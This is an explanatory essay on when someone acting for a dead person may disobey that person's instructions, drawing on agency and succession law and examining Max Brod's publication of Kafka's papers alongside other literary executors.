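# When an agent should disobey the instructions of a principal who has died

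## Acting for someone who has died

People leave instructions for others to carry out after their death. Most concern money and property, some concern a funeral, and a few tell a relative or friend to destroy letters, diaries or an unpublished book. The person who receives such an instruction can no longer discuss it with the person who gave it, and sometimes has good reason to think that obeying would be a mistake. Whether they should then refuse is an old question in law, ethics and literary history. It now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user and have some freedom in how they do so, because they can keep acting after the user dies.

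Suppose a man dies and his sister, clearing his flat, finds a note in his desk: "Burn my papers unread." She may owe something to her brother, who asked, but also to whoever inherits the papers, to the friends whose letters are among them, and perhaps to strangers who would want to read them. The note by itself does not give her a role, and what she may lawfully do depends on the role she holds.

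### The roles

The principal is the person on whose behalf another acts, here the brother. The agent is anyone, or anything, that the principal entrusts with an instruction. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, for someone who has agreed with the principal to act on their behalf and under their control. This definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American case law. DeMott and Tan (2025), who cover English as well as American law, add that such an agent has power to affect the principal's legal relations, for instance by signing a contract in the principal's name. An agent in law is also a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act for another's benefit and not their own. Software can be an agent in the wider sense but not in law because, as Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*,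 it cannot enter a consensual relationship with a person.

An executor is the person named in a will and confirmed by a court to settle the estate by collecting the property, paying the debts and handing over what remains. A literary executor is the person to whom an author entrusts papers and unpublished work. Some authors make that appointment in a will, but a friend who was only asked in conversation may hold the title without any legal power. A trustee legally owns property but must manage it for other people, the beneficiaries, on terms set by the person who created the trust, the settlor.

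Strictly, an heir is a relative who inherits under the default rules that apply when there is no will, or when the will leaves something out. Sitkoff (2018), in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law*, reports that at least half of Americans die without a will. If the brother was one of them, he named no executor, and his papers pass to his heirs regardless of the note in the desk.

### Why death changes the relationship

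Suppose the brother had telephoned his sister a week before he died and asked her to burn the papers, and she had agreed. She would then have had actual authority, which in law means that an agent reasonably believes, when she acts, that the principal wants her to do so. Under the Restatement, that authority ends when she learns of his death. His wish may still be clear, but she can no longer act on it as his legal agent.

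In *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic explanation of why an agent's authority ends when the principal dies. Rousmanier had borrowed money from Hunt and, as security, had given him a power of attorney (written authority to act in another's name) to sell Rousmanier's interest in two ships. Rousmanier could not have revoked the power while he lived, because he had given it in return for the loan, but it still lapsed at his death. Marshall reasoned that an attorney acts in the principal's name and can do only what the principal could do, so a deed in the name of a dead man would be "a manifest absurdity". He allowed an exception where the attorney also holds an interest in the property itself, since that person can sell in their own name.

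When a principal dies during a transfer, whether it stands can depend on whether the agent had already finished his part. Dr. Eugene Capuzzi's will divided his shares in a partnership that owned a racetrack equally among his three children. A few days before he died, he told his son Michael, who held his power of attorney, to transfer the shares to the two sons alone, which cut out his daughter. Michael gave the order on August 10 and 11, 1998. His father died on August 14, and on August 19 the partnership refused to complete the transfer, arguing that the power of attorney had ended when he died. In *In Re Capuzzi Estate* (Cavanagh, 2004), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the transfer must stand because Michael had already done everything an agent had to do. Had he been partway through, he would have had to stop, "regardless of the principal's previously stated wishes", and the shares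 would have passed under the will to all three children.

Legislators have softened the rule for agents who don't know that the principal has died. Under Arizona law, for example, if such an agent acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney (one that outlasts the principal's loss of capacity), the act still binds those who inherit. The sister with the note has no such protection, because she knows he is dead.

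An executor's authority works differently. Marshall explained that a power given in a will cannot exist during the testator's life, because the testator intends it to be used afterwards, and that courts treat it as a trust for whoever is to benefit. Legal systems differ over when the executor's authority begins. In England it comes from the will itself, a rule that the Court of Appeal applied even to a foreign will in *Jennison v Jennison* (2022), according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. According to a judgment in the online law database Indian Kanoon, the dead person's belongings therefore vest in the executor at the moment of death, and probate, the court's confirmation of the will, only proves a title that already exists. An administrator, whom a court appoints when there is no executor, has no title until the court grants it.

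In Minnesota, by contrast, an executor's powers begin on appointment, under the statute section *Time of Accrual of Duties and Powers*, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. Before then, the person named in the will may carry out the dead person's written instructions about the body, funeral and burial. Appointment also validates earlier acts that benefited the estate, but it would be hard to count burning a saleable manuscript as one of them. A named executor who burns papers before appointment is therefore taking a risk in Minnesota that one in London may not be, if the will is valid.

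No living principal directs the executor in either country, so it is unclear whom the executor is working for. The problem is sharper in trust law. A trustee must act solely in the beneficiaries' interests, and traditionally only a beneficiary or a fellow trustee can sue over a breach. Yet judges interpret the trust by looking for the settlor's intention, and Sitkoff argues that the settlor should count as the trustee's primary principal. An instruction to burn valuable papers makes loyalty to the person who died conflict with loyalty to those who would inherit them. The heirs are best placed to sue an executor who destroys the papers, but they have little reason to sue one who keeps them.

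### How much force an instruction has

A clause in a valid will has the most force. Traditionally the testator must put the will in writing and sign it, and at least two witnesses must attest it. Judges insist on these formalities because the best witness is dead by the time anyone asks whether a will is genuine or what it means, which Sitkoff calls the "worst evidence" problem. Even when a will is valid, American law protects the testator's spouse and creditors against it, and judges refuse to enforce some terms on grounds of public policy, meaning that enforcement would harm society.

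A testator also cannot dispose of what belongs to someone else. Marshall's point that attorneys can do only what the principal could do applies to executors too. The brother could have burned the letters his friends sent him, but the letters he sent them belong to them, so he cannot authorise his sister to fetch and burn those. She can pass on his request, and the friends can refuse. The same applies to a borrowed manuscript or an employer's files.

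A will may also contain a precatory wish, a request that expresses a hope and creates no legal duty. Such wishes can be hard to tell from orders. The Supreme Court of California held in *Estate of Kearns* that "I hereby direct" is ordinarily an order but may express only a wish if the rest of the will supports that reading. The word "wish" can also express an order. Chris Collias left the bulk of his estate to his nephew Argirios, whom he also named executor, and added that it was his "desire and wish" that Argirios give half to relatives in Greece. In *Estate of Collias*, Edmonds (1951) wrote for the California Supreme Court that a testator's wish is a command when addressed to an executor and only a request when addressed to someone who inherits. Argirios was both, but the court treated the words as addressed to him as heir, so he kept everything, with at most a moral obligation to share.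 One judge dissented, arguing that Collias had given his nephew the whole estate only so that he could carry out the plan. The New York State Courts say more simply that a testator who expresses a wish or desire has made a request.

Under the California approach, "I wish my papers burned" is probably an order if it is addressed to an executor who has no claim to the papers, but if it is addressed to a friend who inherits them, the friend can decide whether to burn them.

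Instructions left outside a will have much less legal force. An unsigned letter, like the note in the desk, doesn't meet the formal requirements for a will. By 2018, eleven American states would accept a defective document if clear and convincing evidence showed that its author meant it to be a will, and a valid will can sometimes adopt a separate paper by referring to it. Otherwise the letter is only a request. The Canadian legal blog post *"Wishes" and "Requests" Are Not Legally Binding in Will Construction* describes a memorandum that asked for a quarter of the remaining estate to be set aside for a niece in Ukraine. The will did not mention the memorandum, and the court held that it was not binding. The notes in which Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts were similar private papers.

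A spoken request binds even less. A living principal can legally instruct an agent by speech alone, and Dr. Capuzzi's spoken instruction to his son prevailed over a written will. After the principal's death, spoken instructions can at most help a court interpret an unclear clause, and some courts will not consider them even for that.

A deathbed promise gives the agent a kind of moral reason to comply that a note left in a drawer does not. If the sister told her dying brother that she would burn the papers, she gave her word, and he may have stopped looking for someone else to do it. The promise adds little in law. A promise given for nothing in return is not ordinarily a contract, and most American states require writing or unusually strong proof even for real contracts about making wills. Her promise also gives her no power over papers that now belong to somebody else.

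### What the agent loses

According to a comment on the Restatement, quoted by Desai and Riedl, a principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can assess the agent's work, give further instructions and dismiss the agent for as long as the relationship lasts. A principal who has died can no longer do any of these things.

An agent cannot ask a principal who has died what an instruction meant. For example, the agent may not know whether "papers" includes the laptop, the photographs, or the typescript at the publisher's office. Sitkoff (2013) observes that principals can rarely say in advance what an agent should do in every circumstance. This is equally true of living principals, but they can clarify their instructions later.

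A principal who has died can no longer change their mind, or report a change that came too late to write down. Under the Restatement, a living principal's agent loses authority when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. An agent who suspects this can ask the principal. In the Capuzzi case, only a few days separated the instruction from the death, and the judges noted that nobody claimed the doctor had wavered. But the note in the desk might be twenty years old, and the agent can't tell from reading it whether the brother wrote it in a bad winter and forgot it, or reread it every year and left it where it was.

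An agent cannot get a principal's approval after the principal has died. A living principal who learns all the material facts can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty. But if the sister reads a page to check that it is not a bank statement, her brother cannot tell her afterwards that he doesn't mind.

A dead principal cannot complain, so the agent learns nothing from their silence. When a living principal finds out that the papers are still in the drawer and lets the matter rest, that silence is evidence about what the principal wants. The lack of complaint also protects bad agents, because a dead author cannot object, whether the agent keeps a manuscript to sell it or out of conscience.

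### Faithful agency and beneficial disobedience

A faithful agent does what the principal asked, as the principal would have understood it, even when that differs from the literal wording. Suppose a man asked his sister to destroy his papers after his death, and she finds his will among them. She should keep it because, although the will is a paper, he did not mean to include it. She is still following his instructions when she does so.

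Beneficial disobedience means knowingly departing from an instruction because the agent expects a better result for the principal or for others. Suppose the second drawer holds a finished novel that the brother had told everyone he had given up. The note is recent, and he plainly meant it to cover the novel. Under faithful agency the sister should burn it, but under beneficial disobedience she might be right to keep it if she expects it to make his name or to matter to readers. The instruction to burn it unread makes her position worse, because she cannot judge whether the novel is worth saving without reading it. She would have to break one part of the instruction to find out whether she had grounds for breaking the other.

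If the note is twenty years older than the novel, she might conclude that her brother never meant it to cover the book. Keeping the manuscript could then be faithful rather than disobedient, even though she would be doing the same thing. An agent who badly wants to save the papers will be tempted to give this reason whether or not it is true, and a dead principal cannot contradict the agent.

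## Interpretation and disobedience in the case of Kafka and Brod

In 1924 the Prague writer Max Brod found two notes in which his friend Franz Kafka, who had just died, asked him to burn nearly everything Kafka had written. Brod published it instead, beginning with *The Trial*. He defended this decision at length, mainly by arguing that Kafka did not really want the papers burned. If Brod was wrong about that, he was overriding his friend's wishes rather than interpreting them, and needed a different kind of justification.

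### Reading an instruction by its purpose

Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who was the Restatement's reporter (chief drafter), holds that an agent must follow the principal's present wishes as the agent reasonably understands them. As in faithful agency, the agent may not substitute a private theory or preference, but must also consider whether the principal still wants the instruction carried out.

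One of DeMott's examples is a menagerie whose owner tells an agent, "Buy no more horses." Suppose a dealer then offers the agent a zebra. Buying it would comply with the wording, since people don't ordinarily call a zebra a horse. But if the owner gave the order because the stables were full, the agent should turn down the zebra too. If the owner gave it because visitors had grown bored with horses, a zebra may be what the menagerie needs. The agent has to use what he knows about the owner and the business to choose between these readings. Now suppose the dealer offers a superb horse at half price. The agent knows the stables are full and the owner would say no, but he buys it because he is sure it will make the menagerie's fortune. He has disobeyed an order he understood, even if the horse does make a fortune.

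DeMott also uses the example of a captured general who orders his army to surrender. The order is his most recent, but his officers have good reason to think that his captors dictated it, so they should not treat it as what he now wants. Their position is even clearer if he told them before the battle to ignore anything he might send from captivity. An agent can therefore sometimes discount an instruction because of the conditions under which the principal gave it. But any agent who dislikes an order can claim that the principal was not himself, so an agent who makes this argument needs evidence independent of the order, such as the officers' knowledge of the captors.

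Asking what the agent would do if the principal walked in and confirmed that the instruction means just what it appears to mean can help to tell interpretation from disobedience. An agent who was interpreting would then comply, so one who would still refuse was disobeying all along.

The dead have no present wishes in the ordinary sense, and a legal agent loses authority when the principal dies, so DeMott's rule can apply to them only by analogy. One substitute for present wishes is the person's last known wishes, which the agent finds by looking for the latest statement and anything the principal later did to withdraw it. The other is what the person would want now. Working this out is a form of substituted judgment, which means deciding as the absent person would have decided, and it can easily go wrong. Keeping the person's values fixed and updating the facts is fairly safe. The owner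 who stopped buying horses because the stables were full would presumably allow one more after his successors built a second stable. But if the agent also imagines that the person has mellowed or learned to enjoy being famous, the agent can justify almost any answer. It is better to start from the last known wishes and allow for facts that the principal did not know and would plainly have cared about.

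### What Kafka left and what he asked for

Kafka died of tuberculosis on June 3, 1924, aged forty. He had published little and had not finished any of his three novels. According to *Aufbewahrt und nicht verbrannt* (Koch, 2026), a history of the manuscripts, his parents inherited his estate because he had no wife or children. An inventory of the estate listed the manuscripts, along with worn clothes and used books, as having no financial value. After the funeral, his parents invited Brod to go through Kafka's desk. According to an extract on Literary Hub from Benjamin Balint's *Kafka's Last Trial* (2018), Kafka's father signed a contract that gave Brod the right to publish what he found.

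Brod also found the notes, and he printed both in his postscript to the first edition of *The Trial* (1925), which Project Gutenberg reproduces in German. One was written in ink and folded, with Brod's name and address on it. In it Kafka asked him to burn, completely and unread, all the diaries, manuscripts, letters and drawings in the estate, along with anything else Kafka had written or drawn that Brod or other people held. Kafka wanted Brod to ask the others for these things in his name, and anyone who would not hand over letters should at least promise to burn them.

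Kafka wrote the other note in pencil, when he thought he was about to get pneumonia. He listed five books and one story, among them *Metamorphosis* and "A Hunger Artist", as the only works of his that counted. He did not want even these reprinted and would have preferred that they disappear, but he would not stop anyone from keeping them. Brod was to burn everything else as soon as possible, including pieces that magazines had already printed. Kafka preferred that Brod not read the papers first but did not forbid it, and nobody else was to look at them.

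Both notes plainly cover the novels and diaries. They conflict over whether Brod may read the papers, and perhaps over the published books, since the ink note covers all of Kafka's writing in Brod's hands. It therefore matters which note is later, but Kafka neither dated nor sent them. Brod thought the pencil note was older, partly because the paper had yellowed, but scholars have since reversed the order. *Die Zeichnungen* (2023), a volume of Kafka's drawings, dates the ink note to 1921, and Koch dates the pencil note to November 29, 1922. The National Library of Israel's catalogue entry, *Franz Kafkas Nachlassverfügungen ("Testamente")*, dates the ink note to autumn or winter 1921 and the pencil note to November 22, 1922. On either dating, the pencil note, which allowed Brod to read the papers, is Kafka's last known instruction.

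Other people had many of Kafka's papers when he died. Brod had held *The Trial* since 1920 and *The Castle* since 1923. Brod wrote that he "took" the manuscript of *The Trial*, but Ferrarons (2025), in *L'escriptura (im)mutable*, says that Kafka handed it to him in person. Milena Jesenská, Kafka's Czech translator and former lover, had his diaries and the third novel, which Brod later published as *Amerika*. Brod also had drawings that he had been given or had taken out of the wastepaper basket.

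Kafka could not order the destruction of what he had given away, just as the brother could not for the letters he had sent to friends. But *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod* (Cohen, 2015) says that an author's moral right, a legal right to control the work that is separate from owning the paper, could still have covered a ban on publishing it. What Kafka still owned passed to his parents, who let Brod keep and publish it. Brod's authority came from these heirs, not from Kafka's notes, which were not a will. *Who Owns Kafka?*, a review of Balint's book in The Nation, treats the notes as the source of that authority when it suggests that if Brod had any legal right to the papers from the desk, it was only a right to destroy them. The heirs' consent answers the charge that Brod took other people's property, though they could not consent on Kafka's behalf.

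Kafka had already destroyed some of his work himself. Brod found ten large notebooks with only the covers left, and a source he trusted told him that Kafka had burned several writing pads. Dora Diamant, Kafka's companion in his last months, said that he had wanted to burn everything to free himself from "ghosts", and that she had burned papers in front of him. According to Koch, she later admitted to Brod that she had told a story like this as an excuse, because she could not part with the manuscripts. The Gestapo took them in a house search in 1933, and nobody has found them since. But the empty notebooks are evidence enough that Kafka could destroy his work when he chose to. He never got the novels back from his friends to burn them, perhaps because he did not want them burned or could not face doing it.

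Brod later gave the manuscripts he owned to his secretary, Ilse Ester Hoffe. After she died, Israeli courts had to decide whether the manuscripts belonged to her daughters or to the National Library of Israel. The library won in 2012 and again on appeal in 2015 (DW, *Kafka's legacy*, 2015), and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2016.

### Brod's reasons

Brod wrote that some of his reasons were not fit for public discussion. The ones he gave in the postscript were these:

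1. He had told Kafka in 1921 that he would refuse, and Kafka did not appoint anyone else.
2. Kafka went against the pencil note himself by allowing further publication.
3. Kafka wrote both notes when his self-criticism was at its worst, and his last year was much happier.
4. Kafka had resisted nearly every publication in his lifetime and then made his peace with it, and some of his motives for resisting ended with his death.
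5. The papers contained the best work he had ever done.

The first four reasons appeal to fidelity to what Kafka wanted. The value of the work is a different kind of reason, because an author can want even a magnificent book burned. Brod wrote that only the value of the papers had decided him, and that it would have been enough even if he had had no objection at all to the force of Kafka's last wishes. By his own account, then, he was disobeying Kafka, and he would have refused even if Kafka had confirmed the notes in person.

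The claims that Brod was faithful to Kafka are still worth testing. If they are sound, Kafka has much less reason to object to what Brod did. Another executor could also use them to justify publishing a worse manuscript.

When Brod changed jobs in 1921, he told Kafka that he had made a will asking Kafka to destroy certain things. Kafka showed him the outside of the folded note, which was written in ink, and said that his own will would be simple and would ask Brod to burn everything. Brod answered that he would refuse if Kafka seriously expected this. Brod admits that they were joking, but says that each always assumed the other was serious underneath. He argues that Kafka would have found another executor if he had been completely serious.

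The two friends had a history of such requests. Koch quotes a letter of December 1916 in which Brod asked Kafka to burn three packets unopened if he died. Brod described the drawer, the corner of the drawer and the blue writing on the wrapping, and said it was infinitely important to destroy the packets. Kafka replied that the request would be noted but not carried out. Koch sees Kafka's notes as part of this long-running game. He thinks Kafka did not seriously expect Brod to burn anything, and wanted to be free of responsibility for his texts after his death. The exchange makes it more believable that each man felt free to refuse the other. It also weakens the idea that a joking manner meant a request was not serious, since Brod was entirely serious about his.

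Because Brod had refused, he broke no promise. Kafka knew of the refusal and had more than two years to ask someone else, so it is hard to say that he relied on Brod and was let down. But the refusal does not show that Kafka wanted the papers kept. People often keep hoping after a friend says no, and Kafka may have thought that Brod would grant a dying man's request. He may also have had no better candidate, because Brod held two of the novels and knew most of the people who had letters.

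The new dating makes Brod's inference even weaker. Kafka wrote the pencil note about a year after Brod's refusal, and in it he again asked Brod to burn the papers. Brod could reply that Kafka would not have asked the same man again if he had been serious. Both readings fit the facts, and Brod, the only witness to the conversation, had a strong interest in remembering it this way. Even on the most generous reading, his refusal only released him from burning the papers and did not give him permission to publish them. He could have left the decision to Kafka's parents.

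According to Brod, Kafka acted against the pencil note after writing it. He let a newspaper reprint parts of *Meditation*, an early collection that he had said should not appear again. He also gave three new stories, along with "A Hunger Artist", to a publisher, and he was still reading the proofs on his deathbed. This is better evidence than the conversation because it doesn't depend on Brod's memory alone. It shows that Kafka made exceptions for short, finished pieces that he had chosen himself. But a principal can make an exception without withdrawing his instruction, just as the menagerie owner can buy a horse without telling his agent to start buying again. And when Kafka's publisher Kurt Wolff wrote in November 1921 that he would be especially grateful for a novel, Kafka did not answer.

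Brod argues that Kafka's last year took a new and happy turn that cancelled the "self-hatred and nihilism" behind the notes. This is the captured-general argument, with Kafka's despair in place of the captors. It would be a good argument if the despair had been brief, but Kafka had been severe about his work for as long as he had been writing. In 1910 he noted that almost every word he wrote jarred against the next, and in 1917 he told Brod that the pieces he could send him for a public reading meant nothing to him. Brod thought that Kafka judged his writing by the highest religious standard. Someone who holds a harsh standard for more than a decade is acting on his own values, even if his friends wish he had gentler ones. Brod also reports no conversation from that last year in which Kafka took the request back.

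Brod says he used persuasion and cunning to extract almost everything Kafka published, and that Kafka enjoyed the finished books. The Nation quotes him describing this as helping a friend "even against the wish of the friend". This is probably Brod's strongest evidence of how Kafka would have felt about seeing *The Trial* in print. If someone protests each time and is pleased each time, it is reasonable to expect the same again. But Kafka had given in each time before the book appeared, and he could judge the result afterwards. When Brod published the novels, he relied on an approval that Kafka could no longer give or withhold.

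Brod adds that some of Kafka's motives had lapsed. Kafka used to fear that publication would disturb his further work and bring back painful periods of his life, and neither could happen after his death. Brod is interpreting the instruction by its purpose, which is a proper method, like asking whether the stables are still full. It fails here because Kafka wrote the notes for the time after his death, so motives that ended with his death cannot explain what he asked for. Brod himself quotes a letter that gives a motive that did survive. In it, Kafka asked what sense there was in keeping works that had failed artistically, and said he hoped to burn the novels on his next visit.

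Brod could defend his disobedience by appealing to the value of the work, which he was unusually well placed to judge. He had kept *The Trial* for four years, and Kafka had read much of it aloud to him. Few other people would have agreed with him in 1924, when Kafka's collection *A Country Doctor* had received a single review. Cohen asks when a manuscript becomes a cultural asset, given that Kafka's papers became one largely through Brod's efforts. Brod cannot appeal to Kafka's later fame, because he did not know of it when he decided. If he appeals to his own admiration, every devoted friend of a mediocre writer could do the same. Still, he turned out to be right about the novels, and in The Christian Science Monitor's *Franz Kafka* the law professor Lior Strahilevitz guesses that an American court would have agreed with him. But the argument from the work's value would apply equally if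 Kafka had signed a formal will and repeated his request every year, so it cannot support Brod's claim to have been faithful.

### Odysseus and the note that should have burned

Cohen offers a more ambitious defence of Brod's fidelity. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows that the Sirens' singing draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. When he hears the song he gives that order, and they tie him tighter. Cohen thinks that Kafka bound himself in a similar way. Kafka could not reach the perfection he wanted, but he also could not stop writing. Ordering that everything be burned let him continue with a clear conscience, and he gave the order to the friend most likely to ignore it. On this account, Brod carried out Kafka's real wish by disregarding the written one.

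The thought of the fire may well have helped Kafka write, but the comparison with Odysseus counts against Brod. Odysseus had told his crew plainly which order to disobey. Kafka never told Brod to ignore the notes, and the only clear instructions he left were to burn the papers. Cohen's account is also hard to test, because the more insistently Kafka asked for the papers to be burned, the more tightly he would seem to have bound himself. She gives some weight to his leaving the notes in a drawer instead of sending them, but this is weak evidence, because a desk is an ordinary place to leave a letter for a friend to read after one's death.

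In *Who Owns Kafka?*, as Cohen summarises it, the philosopher Judith Butler (2011) argues that each note is itself one of Kafka's manuscripts, so it falls under the order to burn everything. If someone had obeyed the order fully, nobody would have known what it was, and Butler concludes that it should not bind anyone. Cohen replies that Brod was obviously meant to read the note first and burn it afterwards. Cohen is right, because Brod could read the note without defeating its purpose, just as the sister could keep her brother's will.

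Stefanescu's *poets of non arrival in kafka* quotes a passage in which Butler also asks whether the request is a clear directive or only a gesture. If it was a gesture, Kafka was expressing what he felt about his work and did not expect anyone to act. Some of the details in his notes count against this, because he would hardly have needed them if he only wanted to express despair. In the ink note he told Brod to look in the bookcase, the linen cupboard and the desks at home and at the office. In the pencil note he named three women who had letters from him and reminded Brod about some notebooks that Jesenská had.

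### Kundera and open refusal

According to Cohen, the novelist Milan Kundera thought that Brod had betrayed Kafka, but that he too would have published the novels. In *Testaments Betrayed*, Kundera held that authors have the right to decide what belongs to their work. His model was the composer Igor Stravinsky, who told a conductor wanting to cut a passage from one of his pieces, "you're not in your own house". But Kundera admitted that Kafka's three novels would have presented him with Brod's dilemma, because Kafka "wrote nothing greater than these". He would have published them as an exception and said openly that he was breaking a duty to his friend. He complained that Brod had instead created a "model for disobedience to dead friends".

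Cohen finds Kundera's criticism of Brod unfair. Kundera relied on the pencil note, in which Kafka chose the works that counted, and she objects that Kafka may have written it before the order to burn everything. The later dating of the note removes that objection. It is harder to answer her other objection, that both men would have published the same books and Kundera would only have added a confession. She compares him to a sinner who buys an indulgence, and asks what risk he would have run. She also suggests a kinder reading of Kundera, in which Brod had a duty to publish but was also forbidden to, so he should have published, declared the breach and accepted the consequences.

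Kundera describes something close to open refusal, in which the agent declares the disobedience, either to the principal beforehand or to others afterwards, and takes responsibility for it. Brod did much of this. He warned Kafka in 1921, while Kafka could still choose someone else. Soukup's Czech-language discussion of Brod's editing cites an article about Kafka's literary estate that Brod published in 1924. Brod could have hidden his disobedience by burning the notes, but in 1925 he printed both in the same volume as the novel, so readers learned from him of the order to burn it.

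But Brod mixed his admission with arguments that he had not really disobeyed. An executor who reads that Kafka didn't mean his instruction may conclude that dead authors in general don't mean theirs. If Brod had said only that Kafka did mean it and that he refused because the novels were too good to burn, the next executor would have to show that another book was as good. Admitting the breach also leaves the rest of the duty in place, so someone who breaks a friend's instruction to save three novels still has to justify publishing the diaries. An admission can therefore do more than ease the agent's conscience, which at least partly answers Cohen's comparison with an indulgence.

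Cohen is right about the risk, though. Kafka's family had agreed, so nobody was likely to take Brod to court. He answered mainly to the reading public, which had good reason to forgive him. He seems to have had trouble forgiving himself. In his novel *Zauberreich der Liebe* (1928), the narrator takes charge of a dead friend's papers on condition that he destroy them, but locks them in a safe instead. Balint reads the book as the work of a man with a guilty conscience.

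### Keeping, reading and publishing

Refusing to burn the papers committed Brod only to keeping them. He went on to read them, publish the novels and later publish the diaries. Each of these steps needed its own reason, but Brod wrote as though he had made one decision.

Keeping the papers is the easiest step to defend. Brod had told Kafka that he would not burn them, and by keeping them he did only what he had said he would. It also gave him time to look for better evidence if he doubted that Kafka meant the notes, whereas burning the papers could not have been undone. But keeping papers is not entirely safe for their author, because other people can get hold of them. In 1940 Brod put the family's manuscripts in a safe in Jerusalem that belonged to the publisher Salman Schocken, under a written agreement that only Brod or someone he authorised could have access to them. Koch recounts that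 in 1956 Schocken moved them to a bank in Zurich without asking Brod or the family. That year Felice Marasse, Kafka's former fiancée, needed money and sold Schocken the letters that Kafka had wanted her to burn. Schocken agreed to pass them on to an archive after publication. His heirs did not feel bound by this agreement, and in 1987 the letters were sold at auction to a buyer who has never been identified.

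Brod also collected papers from other people, as Kafka had asked. Koch counts this as largely carrying out the second part of the request, and Jesenská gave Brod the diaries and the manuscript of *Amerika*. But Kafka wanted the papers collected so that Brod could burn them, so Brod needed to be open about his intentions here more than in anything else he did after Kafka's death. Unless he told the people he approached that he meant to keep everything, he was using Kafka's request to gain their trust and then doing the opposite of what Kafka wanted.

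Kafka's ink note forbade anyone to read the papers, but his pencil note allowed Brod to read them. If the pencil note is the later one, Brod did not disobey Kafka's last instruction by reading. Brod believed that the pencil note was the older one, however, so he did not have this defence. He did need to read the papers to know whether they were worth saving, although he already knew this about *The Trial*. The sentence that allowed him to read counts heavily against publication, because Kafka added that in any case nobody else was to look. The correct dates therefore weaken Brod's position on everything he did after reading.

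Brod could cite the value of the work and the family's permission as reasons to publish the novels. He also owned the manuscript of *The Trial*, but that did not settle the matter, because Kafka could give a friend a manuscript without agreeing to its publication. Publication also required Brod to make choices that only Kafka had a good claim to make. *The Trial* was unfinished, and the manuscript had no title. Brod ordered the chapters by feel, relying on what he remembered from Kafka's readings. He held back most of the unfinished chapters and moved four lines to make one of them fit. According to Soukup, Brod left out fragments so that the books would look like complete, large-scale novels, and made some changes of meaning that Brod himself called censorship. If the reason for disobeying was that readers should have what Kafka wrote, it was also a reason not to alter the text, so an edition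 that left the gaps visible would have been easier to justify.

Brod's reasons hardly apply to the diaries and letters. He wrote that Kafka had made his peace with publication, but he was talking about stories, and by the best things Kafka had written he meant above all the novels. Kafka had never offered his diaries to a publisher, and in the pencil note he took particular trouble over the letters to three women. Brod seemed to see the difference in 1925, when he wrote that publishing the letters was out of the question for the time being and held back an autobiographical piece. But he did eventually publish the diaries, and Kundera, who would have shared the guilt for publishing the novels, condemned him for this without reservation. In a passage that appears in Eurozine's *Kundera in Slovak, almost*, Kundera describes a man pacing his room in the evening who suddenly notices that the lights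 are on and pulls the curtain, though he is doing nothing wrong and has only himself to hide.

Brod was not responsible for everything of Kafka's that reached print. Kafka's letters to Jesenská had been entrusted before the war to Willy Haas, who sold them to Schocken in 1948 and edited the first edition in 1952. Jesenská had died in the Ravensbrück concentration camp in 1944. In 1963 her daughter, whom Koch considers the letters' real owner, was still asking Haas where they were.

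## Other executors who obeyed or disobeyed

People who defend Brod usually point to the novels he saved. Other executors given similar instructions have had more mixed results. Some saved much weaker books, and one group burned a manuscript that its author had meant people to read.

### Refusals to destroy or withhold

Virgil died in 19 BC with the *Aeneid* unfinished, and ancient writers disagree about what he wanted done with it. Pliny the Elder says that the emperor Augustus overruled Virgil's will by forbidding anyone to burn his poems. Aulus Gellius has the dying Virgil beg his closest friends to burn the *Aeneid*. In the fullest account, a biography handed down by the grammarian Donatus, Virgil asks the poet Varius to burn the poem if anything happens to him, and Varius flatly refuses. During his last illness Virgil keeps calling for the manuscript to burn it himself, but nobody brings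 it. He then leaves his writings to Varius and another friend, Tucca, on condition that they publish nothing he would not have published himself. Varius published the poem on Augustus's orders, with light corrections.

The Paris Review lists Varius and Tucca among those who disobeyed an order to destroy a work. But according to Donatus, Virgil's last instruction was to hold back unfinished work, and he gave that instruction to a man who had already refused to burn the poem. The people who kept the manuscript from Virgil did something more serious than Varius or Brod did, because Virgil was still alive and telling them what he wanted.

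When Vladimir Nabokov died in 1977, he left an unfinished novel, *The Original of Laura*, on 138 index cards. He had told his family to destroy it if he did not finish. His widow, Véra, neither burned the cards nor published them, and after her death the decision fell to their son, Dmitri. The playwright Tom Stoppard, quoted in Discover's *Wishes of the Dead*, said that he would love to read the book but would not, because Nabokov didn't want him to. Dmitri published it in 2009, to cool reviews. He told an interviewer that he had pictured his father appearing with an ironic grin and telling him to go ahead, though Dmitri was supplying that answer himself. He printed the cards almost exactly as he found them, which Brod had not done with Kafka's manuscripts.

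Gabriel García Márquez had dementia when he told his sons that his last novel, *Until August*, did not work and that they must destroy it. After he died in 2014, they kept the drafts, reread them years later and published the book in 2024. They called this an "act of betrayal" in their preface, so they disobeyed openly, much as Kundera had recommended. They also suggested that the illness that stopped their father from finishing the book had stopped him from seeing how good it was. Brod made a similar argument about Kafka's despair, but the sons had better evidence, because they knew about the dementia independently of the instruction. The dementia shows that their father's verdict was unreliable but not that the book was good, and critics disagreed about its quality.

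Michel Foucault, who died in 1984, left an instruction against posthumous publication. His heirs later let editors publish his lecture courses, reasoning that he had already delivered them in public. Then his partner, Daniel Defert, sold his papers to France's national library, including *Confessions of the Flesh*, the fourth volume of *The History of Sexuality*, which Foucault had been correcting when he died. The family decided that if specialists could read it, everyone should be able to, and it appeared in 2018. Each step made the next easier to defend, but the final reason came from Defert's decision to sell the papers, not from new evidence about what Foucault wanted.

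In 1945 Eugene O'Neill left the sealed manuscript of *Long Day's Journey into Night*, a play about his own family, with his publisher, Random House. He instructed Random House not to publish it until twenty-five years after his death, but he never asked anyone to destroy it. He died in 1953. His widow, Carlotta, who controlled the rights, soon asked Random House to publish the play, and its head, Bennett Cerf, refused. When Cerf learned that the law was on her side, he gave the play up, and Yale University Press published it in 1956.

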